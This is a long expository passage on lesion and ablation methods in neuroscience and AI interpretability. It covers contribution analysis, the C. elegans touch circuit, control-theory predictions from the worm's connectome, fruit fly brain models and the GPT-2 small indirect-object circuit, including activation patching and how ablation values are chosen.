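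The game-playing network couldn't learn during the experiments, so inhibition was enough to produce the effect there. Neither simulation can show what happened in Sprague's cats, where both processes may have been at work. The cats' partial recovery after Sprague cut the link between the colliculi is better evidence for inhibition, since it shows that a signal crossing that link was part of the problem.

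The effect also undermines the double dissociation, which neurologists often use to strengthen removal evidence. In a double dissociation, damage to region a impairs one ability and spares another, while damage to region b does the reverse. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016), in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, argue that even this can mislead, because each result still comes from a single injury. They write that, strictly, an investigator would need the scores for every combination of intact and damaged regions.

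### Activity and contribution

Signal tracing leaves the system intact, but it may not avoid these problems. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, tested how far a unit's recorded activity indicates what it contributes. They divided the network's output signal itself among its units, so that at every moment the units' contributions added up to the signal.

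The first experiment used 30 simple waves as inputs to one artificial neuron. When the neuron just added the waves, each wave's contribution matched the wave exactly. When it doubled the total, each contribution doubled. When it squashed the total into the range from −1 to 1, the contributions no longer followed the waves in any simple way, because the effect of each wave depended on the others. With this squashing function, an input of 0.5 adds about 0.46 to the output if the other inputs total zero, but only about 0.003 if they total 3.

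Fakhar and colleagues then used a network of 36 interconnected units trained to continue an irregular signal. Training set only the weights that combine the units' activities into the output. Unit 32's activity stayed near zero, between −0.0003 and 0.007, yet its contribution was large. Some units' contributions rose and fell with their activity, some moved in the opposite direction, and some were unrelated to it.

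The output weights explained much of the mismatch between how much a unit varied and how much it contributed. The unit with the largest weight varied little but contributed a great deal, and the unit with the smallest weight varied a lot but contributed little. If a unit's activity changes by 0.007 and its output weight is 100, the output changes by 0.7. Someone with both the weights and the recordings could therefore have guessed much of what the recordings alone did not show, but brain recordings rarely come with such weights.

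Fakhar and colleagues retrained the output weights after each removal to keep the network stable. A unit's measured contribution is therefore partly a measure of what the remaining units could not learn to replace, which isn't the same as what the unit did in the original network.

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* found a similar gap in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, without retraining it. Fewer groups of units contributed to a typical decision than were active, and a highly active unit could count against the network's answer.

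A small contribution can also hide large effects that cancel. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) examines a neuron in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Images of a 3 made the neuron very active, but it added little to the network's score for 3. The neuron could affect that score along 16,384 paths through the next two layers, some of which raised it and others lowered it. The two totals were similar in size to those for the digits 8 and 9, where the neuron's net effect was large. A measure of overall effect would not distinguish a neuron with weak connections from one with strong connections that oppose each other.

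### The cost of removing parts together

Exact Shapley values are practical to compute only for small systems. With sampling, the number of combinations to test is roughly the number of parts multiplied by the number of sampled orders.

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, used sampling on Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers of eight sub-networks called experts. The model uses two of the eight experts in each layer for each token. The 256 experts have about 10⁷⁷ combinations. Dixit and colleagues sampled 1,000 orders, which took just under nine days on one graphics processor.

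Removing one dominant expert in an early layer caused a 16 per cent drop from an average accuracy of 87.8 per cent on the study's tasks. Removing the other seven experts in its layer made little difference. On a separate set of school mathematics problems, removing the 70 experts that had contributed least to arithmetic lowered accuracy by only 14 per cent. Dixit and colleagues note that their method identifies what each expert contributes to, but not how.

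They also found that looking only at the size of the weights in the wiring diagram can be misleading. In digit classifiers with about 50 hidden neurons and no penalty on large weights, the average size of a neuron's weights barely predicted its importance. The two were more closely related in larger networks or with such a penalty.

With patients, investigators can't choose which regions are damaged together. Zavaglia and colleagues had data on 148 people with strokes and divided each half of the brain into eight regions, which gives 256 possible combinations per side. The patients had only 77 of these patterns of damage on the left side and 72 on the right, so the researchers trained a statistical model to predict scores for the rest. A linear model worked best, but it can represent little of the interaction between regions that joint removal is meant to detect.

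Liu and colleagues raise a network's inputs gradually from zero, without removing any parts, and add up the effect that travels along each path. In one small network, the output is a + b − ab, which matches the belt-and-braces example when a and b are 0 or 1. If both inputs rise together from 0 to 1, the effect of a small increase in a falls steadily from 1 to 0, so its average is ½, the same as the Shapley value. The two measures needn't agree in larger networks, but the path method takes much less computation. Liu and colleagues used a laptop to find the strongest paths in a network with about 10²⁸ paths.

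One number per part or per pair may not capture everything in the data, even when the data are complete. Suppose an output is 1 when an odd number of its three inputs are 1. If any input is unknown and equally likely to be 0 or 1, knowing the others doesn't help predict the output, so the effect depends on all three together. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, prove that standard scores for pairs then either give every pair zero or spread the three-way effect across the pairs, where it looks like cooperation or overlap between two inputs.

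Aghilar and colleagues instead compare what a part adds by itself with the least and the most it adds in any combination. The belt and the braces each add 1 alone and 0 when the other is present, which their method classes as redundancy. When both parts are needed, each adds 0 alone and 1 when the other is present, which it classes as synergy. This separates the two arrangements that had the same Shapley value, but an exact answer still requires testing every combination. For ten attention heads in the language model GPT-2 small, that meant 1,024 combinations. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses joint removal to look for backup components in such models.

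## A worm's touch response: removal guided by a wiring diagram

With a wiring diagram, an investigator can choose which parts to remove instead of working through every combination. Biologists have done this most thoroughly with *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a transparent worm about a millimetre long. The adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons, each of which can be recognised and named in every animal. In 1986 John White and colleagues published a map of its nervous system, or connectome, which they had traced through electron microscope images of very thin slices.

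The worm backs away when someone strokes its front half with a fine hair, and moves forward when they stroke its rear half. In *The neural circuit for touch sensitivity in Caenorhabditis elegans*, Chalfie, Sulston and colleagues (1985) worked out which neurons produce these movements. They traced the connections among the likely cells, then used a laser to kill the precursors of chosen neurons so that the worm grew up without them. Their circuit has six touch cells, five pairs of interneurons (neurons that link other neurons) and 69 motor neurons, which drive the muscles.

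### From a missing response to a role

A worm without its two PVC interneurons, one on the left and one on the right, doesn't move forward when someone touches its tail. A worm without its two PLM touch cells fails in the same way.

Given these two results alone, either pair of cells might sense the touch, pass the signal on, drive the muscles, or only keep some other neuron excitable enough to respond. The two pairs could also come in either order, because removing either one has the same effect, as with the stages of the radio.

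In the wiring diagram, the PLM cells connect to PVC, and PVC connects to the DB and VB motor neurons, which produce forward movement. PVC could therefore carry the touch signal from the PLM cells to the motor neurons. General weakness is an unlikely explanation, because the response to head touch uses other interneurons, AVD and AVB.

The diagram alone would not have been enough either. Chalfie and colleagues found that the touch cells also connect to many cells that probably have nothing to do with movement. Yan, Vértes and colleagues (2017) report in *Network control principles predict neuron function in the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome* that removing any single class of neurons from the adult worm leaves some path from the touch cells to the muscles. The response to tail touch still fails without PVC, so the worm relies on the route through PVC, and the other routes can't carry enough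 of the signal to replace it.

According to *Interlocked transcription factor feedback loops maintain and restore touch sensation*, researchers have since confirmed PVC's role by stimulating the cells with light and recording their activity. The same paper describes experiments that disabled *cfi-1*, a gene active in both PVC and the motor neurons. Worms that lacked the gene only in the motor neurons responded normally to tail touch, but the response required the gene in PVC.

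The sixth touch cell, PVM, responds to gentle touch at the rear of the worm, but *Mechanosensory molecules and circuits in C. elegans* describes it as neither necessary nor sufficient for the escape movement. Someone who only recorded from PVM would probably include it in the escape circuit by mistake, and someone who only removed it might conclude that it doesn't sense touch.

Head touch was harder to work out because the adult has two pathways for it, one through AVD and one through AVB. The AVB pathway appears only as the worm matures, so removing AVD takes away a young worm's only pathway but leaves an adult with another. Worms can still move backwards after losing either AVD or another pair of interneurons, AVA, but not after losing both, as Towlson and Barabási (2020) note in *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system*. Both pairs connect to the motor neurons for backward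 movement, which gave the experimenters a reason to remove them together.

### Predicting the result before the removal

Yan and colleagues worked in the opposite order, first using the full wiring diagram to predict which neurons a worm needs for movement, then killing some of those neurons to test the predictions. Their diagram had 279 neurons and 95 muscles, with 2,194 one-way connections between neurons, plus 1,028 gap junctions (direct electrical links that work both ways).

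The question, borrowed from control engineering, is how many muscles the touch cells can control independently. Suppose one neuron feeds two muscles, with connection strengths of 2 and 3. If both muscles start at rest and respond in proportion to the neuron's signal, the second will always be 1.5 times as active as the first. Although the signal reaches both muscles, the neuron can't activate one without the other, so only one of the two is independently controllable.

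For the whole worm, Yan and colleagues approximated the nervous system with linear equations:

ẋ = Ax + Bu, y = Cx

Here x lists the activity of every neuron and muscle, and ẋ is its rate of change. A holds the connections, B marks the touch cells that receive the outside signal u, and C picks out the muscles. The number of independently controllable muscles is the rank of the matrix [CB, CAB, CA²B, …], which is the largest number of its rows that can be chosen so that none is a linear combination of the others. Each successive block corresponds to the signal travelling one more step along the connections. The method requires knowing which connections exist but not how strong they are.

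Yan and colleagues calculated that 89 of the 95 muscles in the intact worm were independently controllable. They then deleted each of the 103 classes of neurons from the wiring diagram in turn and recalculated. Most deletions made no difference, but nine reduced the number. Biologists had already linked eight of those nine classes to movement. The ninth was a single neuron called PDB, which nobody had reported removing.

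PDB is one of five motor neurons through which the touch signal reaches a group of seven muscles near the tail. With all five neurons in place, the worm can control five of the seven muscles independently. Removing PDB leaves four neurons, so the worm can control only four muscles independently. The signal still reaches all seven, so checking only for broken paths would miss this loss.

Yan and colleagues killed PDB in 43 worms and put 35 others through the same procedure without killing the cell. Worms sometimes turn round by bending very deeply, usually towards the belly. The worms with PDB bent towards the belly in 81.9 per cent of these turns, and the worms without it in 63.8 per cent.

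The second, more specific prediction distinguished among the worm's six motor neurons of a type called DD, which biologists thought had similar patterns of connection. The calculation predicted that losing DD04, DD05 or DD06 would reduce the worm's control of its muscles, but losing DD01, DD02 or DD03 would not. DD01 to DD03 belong to a set of 27 neurons that supply 16 muscles, so losing one still leaves more than enough. DD04 to DD06 belong to a set of 13 neurons that supply 15 muscles, so after losing one, the worm can control one fewer muscle. In the experiments, worms without DD04 or DD05 moved their tails less as they crawled forward, while worms without DD02 or DD03 showed no significant change.

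The DD result is the more convincing of the two because it includes correct predictions that removing certain neurons would have no effect. But the group without DD03 had only 21 worms, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. The tests also didn't match the theory exactly. Yan and colleagues calculated how well touch signals could control the muscles, but they measured worms crawling freely on food. The theory also predicted that losing PDB would impair control, but not that the worm would lose its preference for turning towards the belly.

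The calculation also initially missed three classes of interneuron, AVB, AVD and PVC, which Chalfie and colleagues had identified as central to the touch response. Yan and colleagues found them only when they calculated how well the touch cells could control the motor neurons instead of the muscles. That brought the total to 12 classes, 11 of which earlier experiments had already implicated.

Even so, this use of wiring went much further than the grouping program that Jonas and Kording applied to the 6502. Yan and colleagues knew which cells received the input and which produced the output, and they studied one behaviour. They point out that the diagram alone can't distinguish two behaviours that have the same inputs and outputs.

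### Removing neurons in pairs and triples

Towlson and Barabási used the same method to find neurons that matter only in combination. They simulated removing all 38,781 pairs and all 3,580,779 triples of the 279 neurons, far more than anyone could test on worms.

Removing any one of twenty neurons reduces control, and nearly all of the 5,428 pairs whose removal reduces control include at least one of these neurons. Towlson and Barabási found 57 other pairs in which removing either neuron alone doesn't reduce control but removing both does. One such pair is VA09 and VA10. Two muscles depend on these neurons and two others, and the four neurons probably carry three independent signals. At least two signals remain if only one of VA09 and VA10 is removed, but probably only one remains if both are, and the worm can then no longer control the two muscles separately.

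Another 46 triples matter only when all three neurons are removed. In one group, six neurons supply four muscles. Removing any two of the six causes no loss, but removing any three leaves at most three signals for four muscles. There are 20 ways to choose three neurons from six, so this group accounts for 20 of the 46 triples.

Towlson and Barabási didn't test these predictions about redundancy on worms. They note that 30 of the 57 pairs include a neuron from a region where the wiring data are partial or missing. In their equations, removing a second neuron never restores control lost by removing the first, so their method can't represent cases like the Sprague effect or the loop in the Space Invaders network that only cancelled the harm done by another connection.

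Real experiments that removed neurons in combination have produced some surprising results. Towlson and Barabási describe studies in which worms kept pumping food through the throat after losing every neuron in the throat's own nervous system. In another study, removing four classes of chemical-sensing neuron together sent every larva into a dormant form that normally appears only in harsh conditions, but removing smaller sets of those neurons did not.

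A diagram's predictions also depend on what the investigator calculates from it. Bacik, Schaub and colleagues (2016), in *Flow-based network analysis of the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome*, modeled signals spreading along the connections and looked for groups of neurons that retained them for a long time. They then simulated removing each neuron and each pair of neurons to see which removals disrupted the groups. Removing DD03 was one of the most disruptive. Yan and colleagues' calculation classed DD03 as dispensable, and their worms moved normally without it. The two calculations measure different things, so the experiment doesn't refute the flow analysis, but a neuron's importance to the flow of signals isn't a reliable guide to what a worm will do without it.

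### Signals that don't follow the wires

The worm's wiring diagram shows where neurons touch, but usually not how strong a connection is or whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. Removal experiments can help fill in these details. Towlson and Barabási describe a study by Rakowski and colleagues, who removed combinations of interneurons from real worms and from a computer model. Rakowski's group worked out which connections were probably excitatory and which inhibitory by finding the combination of the two that made the model behave like the animals.

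A more direct method is to activate one neuron and watch the others. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, did this for most of the worm's head. They engineered worms whose neurons can be activated by a focused beam of light and glow more brightly when active. In 113 animals, they activated one neuron every 30 seconds and recorded the rest, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66 per cent of the possible pairs in the head. This is like forcing a value at one wire of the hidden logic circuit and reading nearly all the others.

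By a strict statistical test, 1,310 pairs (6 per cent) showed a reliable response. Some results fitted the anatomy well. For instance, activating the right AVJ neuron produced activity in the touch interneuron AVD, which it connects to. Directly connected pairs were also more likely to respond than pairs several steps apart.

But many directly connected pairs reliably showed no response. Randi and colleagues also built a simulation from the wiring diagram, including indirect routes, and estimated the signs of the connections from gene activity. Neurons predicted to respond strongly tended to respond more, but the overall match was poor. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the simulation scored below 0, so guessing the average response every time would have been more accurate. Adjusting the strengths and signs to fit the measurements as closely as possible, without adding connections,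 improved the agreement, but it remained poor.

One reason is that neurons also release chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid to cells they don't touch. Many of these are neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules. To look for their effects, Randi and colleagues repeated the measurements in 18 worms with a mutation that blocks the main way of releasing them. In normal worms, activating a neuron called RID strongly excited three types of neuron it doesn't connect to directly. The shortest routes along the wiring take two or three steps and rely on single contacts that exist in only one of four mapped worms. In the mutants, the responses shrank or disappeared.

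Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that responded in normal worms but reliably failed to respond in the mutants. One pair was the left and right AVD cells from the touch circuit. Activating the right cell strongly activated the left, although three of the four maps show no connection between them and the fourth shows a very weak one. Signals between pairs of this kind were about as fast as those between other pairs.

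Killing a neuron removes the chemicals it releases as well as its connections. The resulting change in behaviour is real, but an investigator who explains it from the wiring diagram alone may identify the wrong pathway. The PVC account is fairly safe because recordings and light stimulation also support it.

The measurements also have weaknesses. Randi and colleagues held the worms still, and the engineered strain crawled at only 0.02 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms. They could see inhibition only in neurons that were already active. Some of the mismatch may also come from the simulation's assumptions about timing. Even so, their measurements predicted how neurons fluctuate together in an unstimulated worm better than the anatomical models did. The later study *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* describes the exact relationship between the worm's wiring,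 activity and behaviour as unresolved.

### One wiring diagram, several rhythms

A small cluster of neurons, the stomatogastric ganglion, controls the muscles that crabs and lobsters use to grind and filter food in the stomach. It has 26 to 30 neurons depending on the species, according to *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits*. It produces a fast rhythm that repeats about every second and a slow one that repeats about every 5 to 15 seconds.

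In the early 1980s Eve Marder and Judith Eisen recorded from three types of neuron in the lobster's fast circuit, called AB, PD and LP. As Marder (2015) recalls in *Understanding Brains*, they realised "to our horror" that nine different circuits fitted their recordings. LP activity inhibited AB, but the recordings couldn't show whether LP acted on AB directly or through the PD neurons, which are electrically linked to AB. They used light to inactivate neurons singly and in pairs, and found that the inhibition travelled through PD. Removal could settle this question because they had a short list of possible circuits that would give different results.

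Biologists have since mapped the ganglion's connections, but these alone don't determine which rhythm the ganglion will produce. Peptides and other chemicals from elsewhere in the nervous system change the properties of the neurons and the strengths of their connections. Randi and colleagues describe the effect as selecting from a menu of possible circuits. In the crab, for example, a neuron called MCN5 releases one such peptide and drives a version of the slow rhythm, according to the circuit diagram in *Feeding state-specific hormonal tuning of neural circuit modulation*. *Mass Spectrometry of Single GABAergic Somatic Motorneurons Identifies a Novel Inhibitory Peptide* uses this ganglion to argue that a wiring diagram is incomplete without such chemicals. A neuron that is indispensable in the presence of one chemical may do little in the presence of another, so the result of a removal holds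 only for the chemical conditions of the experiment.

Marder also describes a simulation of five neurons, loosely based on the crab's ganglion, in which changing the strengths of the connections made the same wiring behave in many different ways. Three different mechanisms produced almost identical changes in the rhythm, because signals could travel by parallel paths. She concludes that a change in a circuit's output can't reveal the circuit's structure, and that the wiring diagram is only a starting point. But her own lobster experiment suggests that such changes can distinguish between circuits an investigator has already listed.

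### Models of the fruit fly's brain

The fruit fly's central brain has more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections, too many to trace a signal through by eye. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the complete wiring diagram into a simulation. Each model neuron has a voltage that drifts back to a resting level. When a connected neuron fires, the voltage moves up or down in proportion to the number of connections between them. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. A separate program predicts which chemical messenger each neuron uses, and this determines whether the model neuron excites or inhibits others. The only adjustable number in the model is the size of a single connection's effect.

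Shiu and colleagues tested the model mainly on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. The motor neuron MN9 lifts the proboscis's largest segment. Activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire in every run. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 runs, so the result depends on the fly's particular wiring.

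They then silenced the 200 neurons that responded most to sugar, one at a time. They counted a neuron as required if silencing it cut MN9's firing by at least 20 per cent at any of eight levels of sugar signal. The effects were generally largest when the signal was weak. With a strong signal, other neurons could make up for the loss, so whether a neuron looked necessary could depend on the signal's strength. In the model, 47 neurons responded to sugar and could drive MN9 when activated, but only 14 of these were also required.

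Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and trigger feeding. All ten responded in the model, and eight drove MN9. Five of the ten are necessary for flies to start feeding on sugar, and the model identified three of these at the 20 per cent cut-off. It predicted the effects of switching a neuron on better than the effects of switching it off, although ten types are too few to conclude much from the difference.

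A larger test used 106 types of neuron in the fly's feeding region. Shiu and colleagues activated each one with light in living flies and checked whether the proboscis lifted:

| | Proboscis lifted | Proboscis didn't lift |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted that MN9 would fire | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted that it wouldn't | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. Predicting "no movement" every time would have scored 87 per cent, because few types have any effect. The model's record on the 14 types that lift the proboscis is a fairer measure. It found 10 of them and wrongly named only one other type.

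It also correctly predicted the effect of a group of taste neurons, known by the receptor Ir94e, whose role in feeding was unclear. In the model, these neurons reduced MN9's response to sugar unless the sugar signal was strong. In living flies, activating them with light made the flies less likely to extend the proboscis to a weak sugar solution, but not to one 20 times as concentrated.

One of the model's failures has a plausible explanation. Activating a type of neuron called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, but it did nothing in the model. Phantom appears to inhibit a neuron called Scapula, which inhibits one called Roundup, which drives MN9. Activating Phantom should therefore free Roundup from inhibition. But every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting Scapula has no effect.

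The other failure involved a neuron type called Usnea and resembles the problem in the worm. Flies need Usnea to feed normally, and activating it triggers feeding, but the model predicted neither. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea works through neuropeptides. They reduced the activity of a gene needed to make neuropeptides in only the Usnea cells, and the flies showed the same fault as when Usnea was silenced. A model that contains only connections cannot represent this kind of signal.

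Researchers have also made predictions from the fly's wiring diagram without simulating the whole brain. *Connectomes*, a review of research with wiring diagrams, describes a study of the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord. The study mapped the neurons that connect to the outgoing fibres of 1,314 neurons that carry commands down from the brain. Eight of the neurons it found, of a type called AN08B098, connect to the giant fibres, which trigger the fly's escape. No earlier experiment had linked these eight to escape. When the researchers activated them with light, the giant fibres became easier to excite. This confirms that the connection works and shows the direction of its effect. To find out whether a fly relies on these neurons to escape, someone would have to silence them and startle the fly.

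## GPT-2 small: how the parts of one circuit were given their roles

Nearly every component of a language model can affect every later one, so the model's wiring diagram rules out far fewer roles than a worm's does. Researchers therefore have to measure which connections matter for a given task.

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues made the best-known attempt to assign roles to the parts of a circuit. They studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model completes the sentence with "Mary". They generated many such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their main measure was the margin, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the other one. The margin averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about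 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name scored higher in 99.3 per cent of sentences.

### The proposed circuit

A simple procedure solves the task. It lists the names so far, drops any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argued that 26 of the model's 144 heads carry out this procedure. They write head 6 of layer 9 as 9.6, counting both layers and heads from 0.

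| Group | Heads | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate Token Heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", find the first one and record its position |
| Induction Heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Do the same by way of the word after the first "John" |
| S-Inhibition Heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Bring that record to the end of the sentence and steer the Name Mover Heads away from "John" |
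| Name Mover Heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the scores of the names they draw from |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Copy names when the Name Mover Heads are missing |

The S stands for the subject of the sentence, here John. The two Negative Name Mover Heads make the right answer less likely. The researchers speculated that these heads keep the model from being overconfident, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

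### Patching one path at a time

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards, as Angluin's learner does with a hidden logic circuit. Their main tool was a form of activation patching, the name for copying an internal value between runs, as in the example of France and Italy. Ordinary activation patching lets the copied value affect the answer by every route at once. To isolate the direct route from one head to a later component, they did the following:

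1. They ran the model on a normal sentence, and on a sentence from the same template with three unrelated names, which has no right answer.
2. They reran the normal sentence with the head's output taken from the three-name run. They held every other head at its normal output and recorded the input that the later component now received.
3. They ran the normal sentence once more, changed only that input, and measured the margin.

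Holding the other heads fixed isolates the path being tested, as holding the side wires fixed does in a circuit test. The feed-forward layers could still respond, so a route through them counted as direct.

### The Name Mover Heads

The first step was to find heads that directly affect the output. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the margin sharply, and patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. These results did not establish whether a head that raises the margin does so by promoting "Mary" or by suppressing "John", or whether it does so only in sentences of this kind.

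Attention patterns narrowed down what the three helpful heads do. At the end of the sentence, these heads put an average of 59 per cent of their attention on "Mary". Across sentences, the more a head attended to a name, the more it added to that name's score, with a correlation above 0.81.

Wang and colleagues then examined the head's weights. One set determines where the head draws from, and another determines what it copies. The researchers multiplied the model's internal code for a name by the copying weights, then by the table that converts the residual stream into word scores. This gives the output the head would produce if it drew from that name alone. The name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

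Together, the three findings fully describe the heads' role, which is to take in a name from earlier in the text, copy it, and raise its score in the output. The test on the weights is the most important evidence that this role is general, because it doesn't depend on how the heads behaved in sentences about shops and drinks. With the sign of the copying weights reversed, the two harmful heads scored 98 per cent on the same test, so they also handle names in general but lower their scores.

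### The S-Inhibition Heads

Wang and colleagues next asked why the Name Mover Heads draw from "Mary" and not "John". A head weights positions by matching a query, computed at the current position, against a key at each earlier one. The researchers patched the paths from each earlier head into the Name Mover Heads' queries. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 had the largest effects. When the researchers patched all four paths together, the Name Mover Heads drew more from the first "John" and less from "Mary".

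So the four heads keep the Name Mover Heads off "John", but they could do it in two ways. They could pass on the name itself ("avoid John") or its place ("avoid the second name in the sentence"). Removing the heads would delete both signals, so it can't distinguish them. The researchers instead replaced the four heads' outputs with their outputs on sentences that changed one signal or both. For example, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" has the same repeated name as the original but in the other place. The margins were:

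| Name signal | Place signal unchanged | Place signal reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| An unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name in the sentence | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the place was enough to make the model prefer "John". Pointing to the wrong name halved the margin but didn't reverse it. The results roughly fit a sum:

margin ≈ 2.31 × place + 0.99 × name

Here "place" is 1 or −1, and "name" is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. The place signal therefore counts for more than twice as much as the name signal. The place signal seems to be relative, because adding text in front of the sentence didn't change the result, but Wang and colleagues couldn't say exactly what form it takes.

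The researchers traced the position signal back to the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads. Patching in these heads' outputs from sentences with the names in other positions lowered the margin at least 88 per cent as much as patching the S-Inhibition Heads did. Patching in outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8 per cent of that effect.

There is less evidence for the roles of these earlier groups. The researchers checked the heads' attention patterns on sequences of random words, but didn't have time to examine the Duplicate Token Heads' weights. Induction heads were already known for predicting that a repeated word will be followed by the same word as last time. In this circuit, their output instead points to a position, and the study didn't establish how it does so.

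### What to put in place of a removed head

Removing an attention head means replacing its output with another value, because later components still add up whatever is in its place. Zero can be an unusual input for the rest of the model, since a later unit may rely on the head's average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues found that replacing outputs with zero gave noisy results, and they used averages instead.

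The researchers also had to choose which sentences to average over. Every sentence in the task repeats a name, so an average over those sentences would preserve the fact that a name is repeated. They instead averaged over sentences from the same template that contain three different names. This removes the information that a name is repeated, and which name it is, but keeps the grammar and the fact that a name should come next.

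A made-up example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose a unit receives a signal of 4 from elsewhere in the model, adds a head's output h and subtracts 10, and that its activation is the margin:

margin = max(0, 4 + h − 10)

In nine sentences out of ten, h is 10 and the margin is 4. In the tenth, both are 0, so the average margin is 3.6.

| Replacement value | Number used | Average change in the margin |
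|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 3.6 |
| Average | 9 | 1.2 |
| Resampled from one of the ten sentences at random | 10 or 0 | 0.72 |
| Optimised | 10 | 0.4 |

The head looks responsible for the entire margin when its output is replaced with zero, but for only a ninth of it when the output is replaced with the optimised value. The output hardly varies, so it carries little information about the sentence. It mainly brings the unit to the point where a signal of 4 from elsewhere can get through, and replacing the output with zero blocks that signal.

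*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of damage that replacing a component's value can do. Deletion removes the information the component carried about the input. Spoofing inserts false information, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or put it in a state that never arose in training. For example, suppose a model relies on one component to tell two inputs apart. Without that component's information, the model should give each answer a probability of one half. If an experimenter instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the model is certain of the wrong answer.

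To fix this, they search for the constant that keeps the altered model's output as close as possible to the original. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average. The expected damage from a randomly drawn value is an average over the possible values, so it can't be lower than the damage from the best one. Any extra damage from using zero, the component's average output or a resampled value must therefore come from spoofing.

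Li and Janson measured how much removing each head and feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small damaged performance on the indirect-object task. For the median component, the damage with the optimised value was 11.1 per cent of that with zero, 33.0 per cent of that with the average and 17.7 per cent of that with a resampled value. Most of the importance a typical component appeared to have when its output was replaced with zero therefore came from the choice of zero.

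The optimised value isn't neutral either, because the search adjusts it until the output looks right and could activate a route that the model doesn't normally take. Li and Janson acknowledge this but consider it unlikely in complicated tasks, because spare routes would waste capacity. That argument is weaker for this circuit, which has eight backup heads.

### What removal alone would have shown

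If Wang and colleagues had relied only on removing heads, they could easily have missed the Name Mover Heads. Removing all three together lowered the margin by just 5 per cent, because other heads took over the copying. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that the margin fell by 0.28 from 2.57, about 11 per cent, which is still small for the heads that contribute most directly to the answer.

Removal does find the earlier groups of heads. In a version of the model that kept only the 26 heads, the margin was roughly 3. It fell to 0.24 without the S-Inhibition Heads, 0.60 without the Duplicate Token Heads, 0.97 without the Induction Heads and 1.31 without the Previous Token Heads. But these results differ only in size, so an investigator couldn't tell from them which group finds the repeated name, which one carries the result to the end of the sentence, or that most of the message is a position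 in the sentence and not a name. Removing the two Negative Name Mover Heads raised the margin to 4.07, so an investigator could label them harmful without learning that they handle names.

Replacing the output of the first feed-forward layer had the largest effect of any single replacement, reversing the sign of the margin, but the study didn't work out that layer's role. Removing any other feed-forward layer did little, though removing all the layers after the first together took the margin to −1.1. The researchers left the feed-forward layers out of the circuit because only attention heads move information between words, which is the main part of this task. These layers are still necessary for the right answer, and the proposed algorithm doesn't explain what they contribute.

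### Three tests of a circuit

Wang and colleagues tested their 26-head circuit as a whole in three ways. They ran the circuit by replacing the outputs of all the other heads with averages. In each test, F is the average margin, M is the full model and C is the circuit.

Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit's performance, F(C), matches the model's, F(M). The two differed by 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the margin.

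A circuit can pass this test and still leave out parts that the model uses. If the model has two identical chains, like the belt and braces, a circuit containing one of them is perfectly faithful. Completeness therefore asks whether the circuit and the model still match after the same heads are gone from both. For every subset K of the circuit, the difference

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. There are about 67 million subsets of 26 heads, so the researchers could only sample them. The difference was small for ten random subsets and for each group of heads. But when they built subsets one head at a time, choosing whichever head made the mismatch worse, they found differences of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original margin. The worst subsets mixed heads from several groups, one of them being 10.7, 5.5, 2.2 and 4.11, and the researchers couldn't explain them.

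The minimality test checks whether each head belongs in the circuit. A head passes if removing it changes the margin once some set of other heads has also been removed. All 26 heads passed, but a small change was enough. Removing head 9.0 or 11.9 lowered the margin by only 0.04, from 0.45 to 0.41, and only after several other heads had been removed.

The researchers also built a simpler circuit from 13 heads, without the backup and negative groups. It came within 0.1 of the model's margin, closer than the full circuit did. But removing random subsets of heads, or whole groups, revealed its incompleteness much more easily than the full circuit's. Judging by faithfulness alone would therefore have favoured the simpler circuit, even though it left out more of what the model uses.

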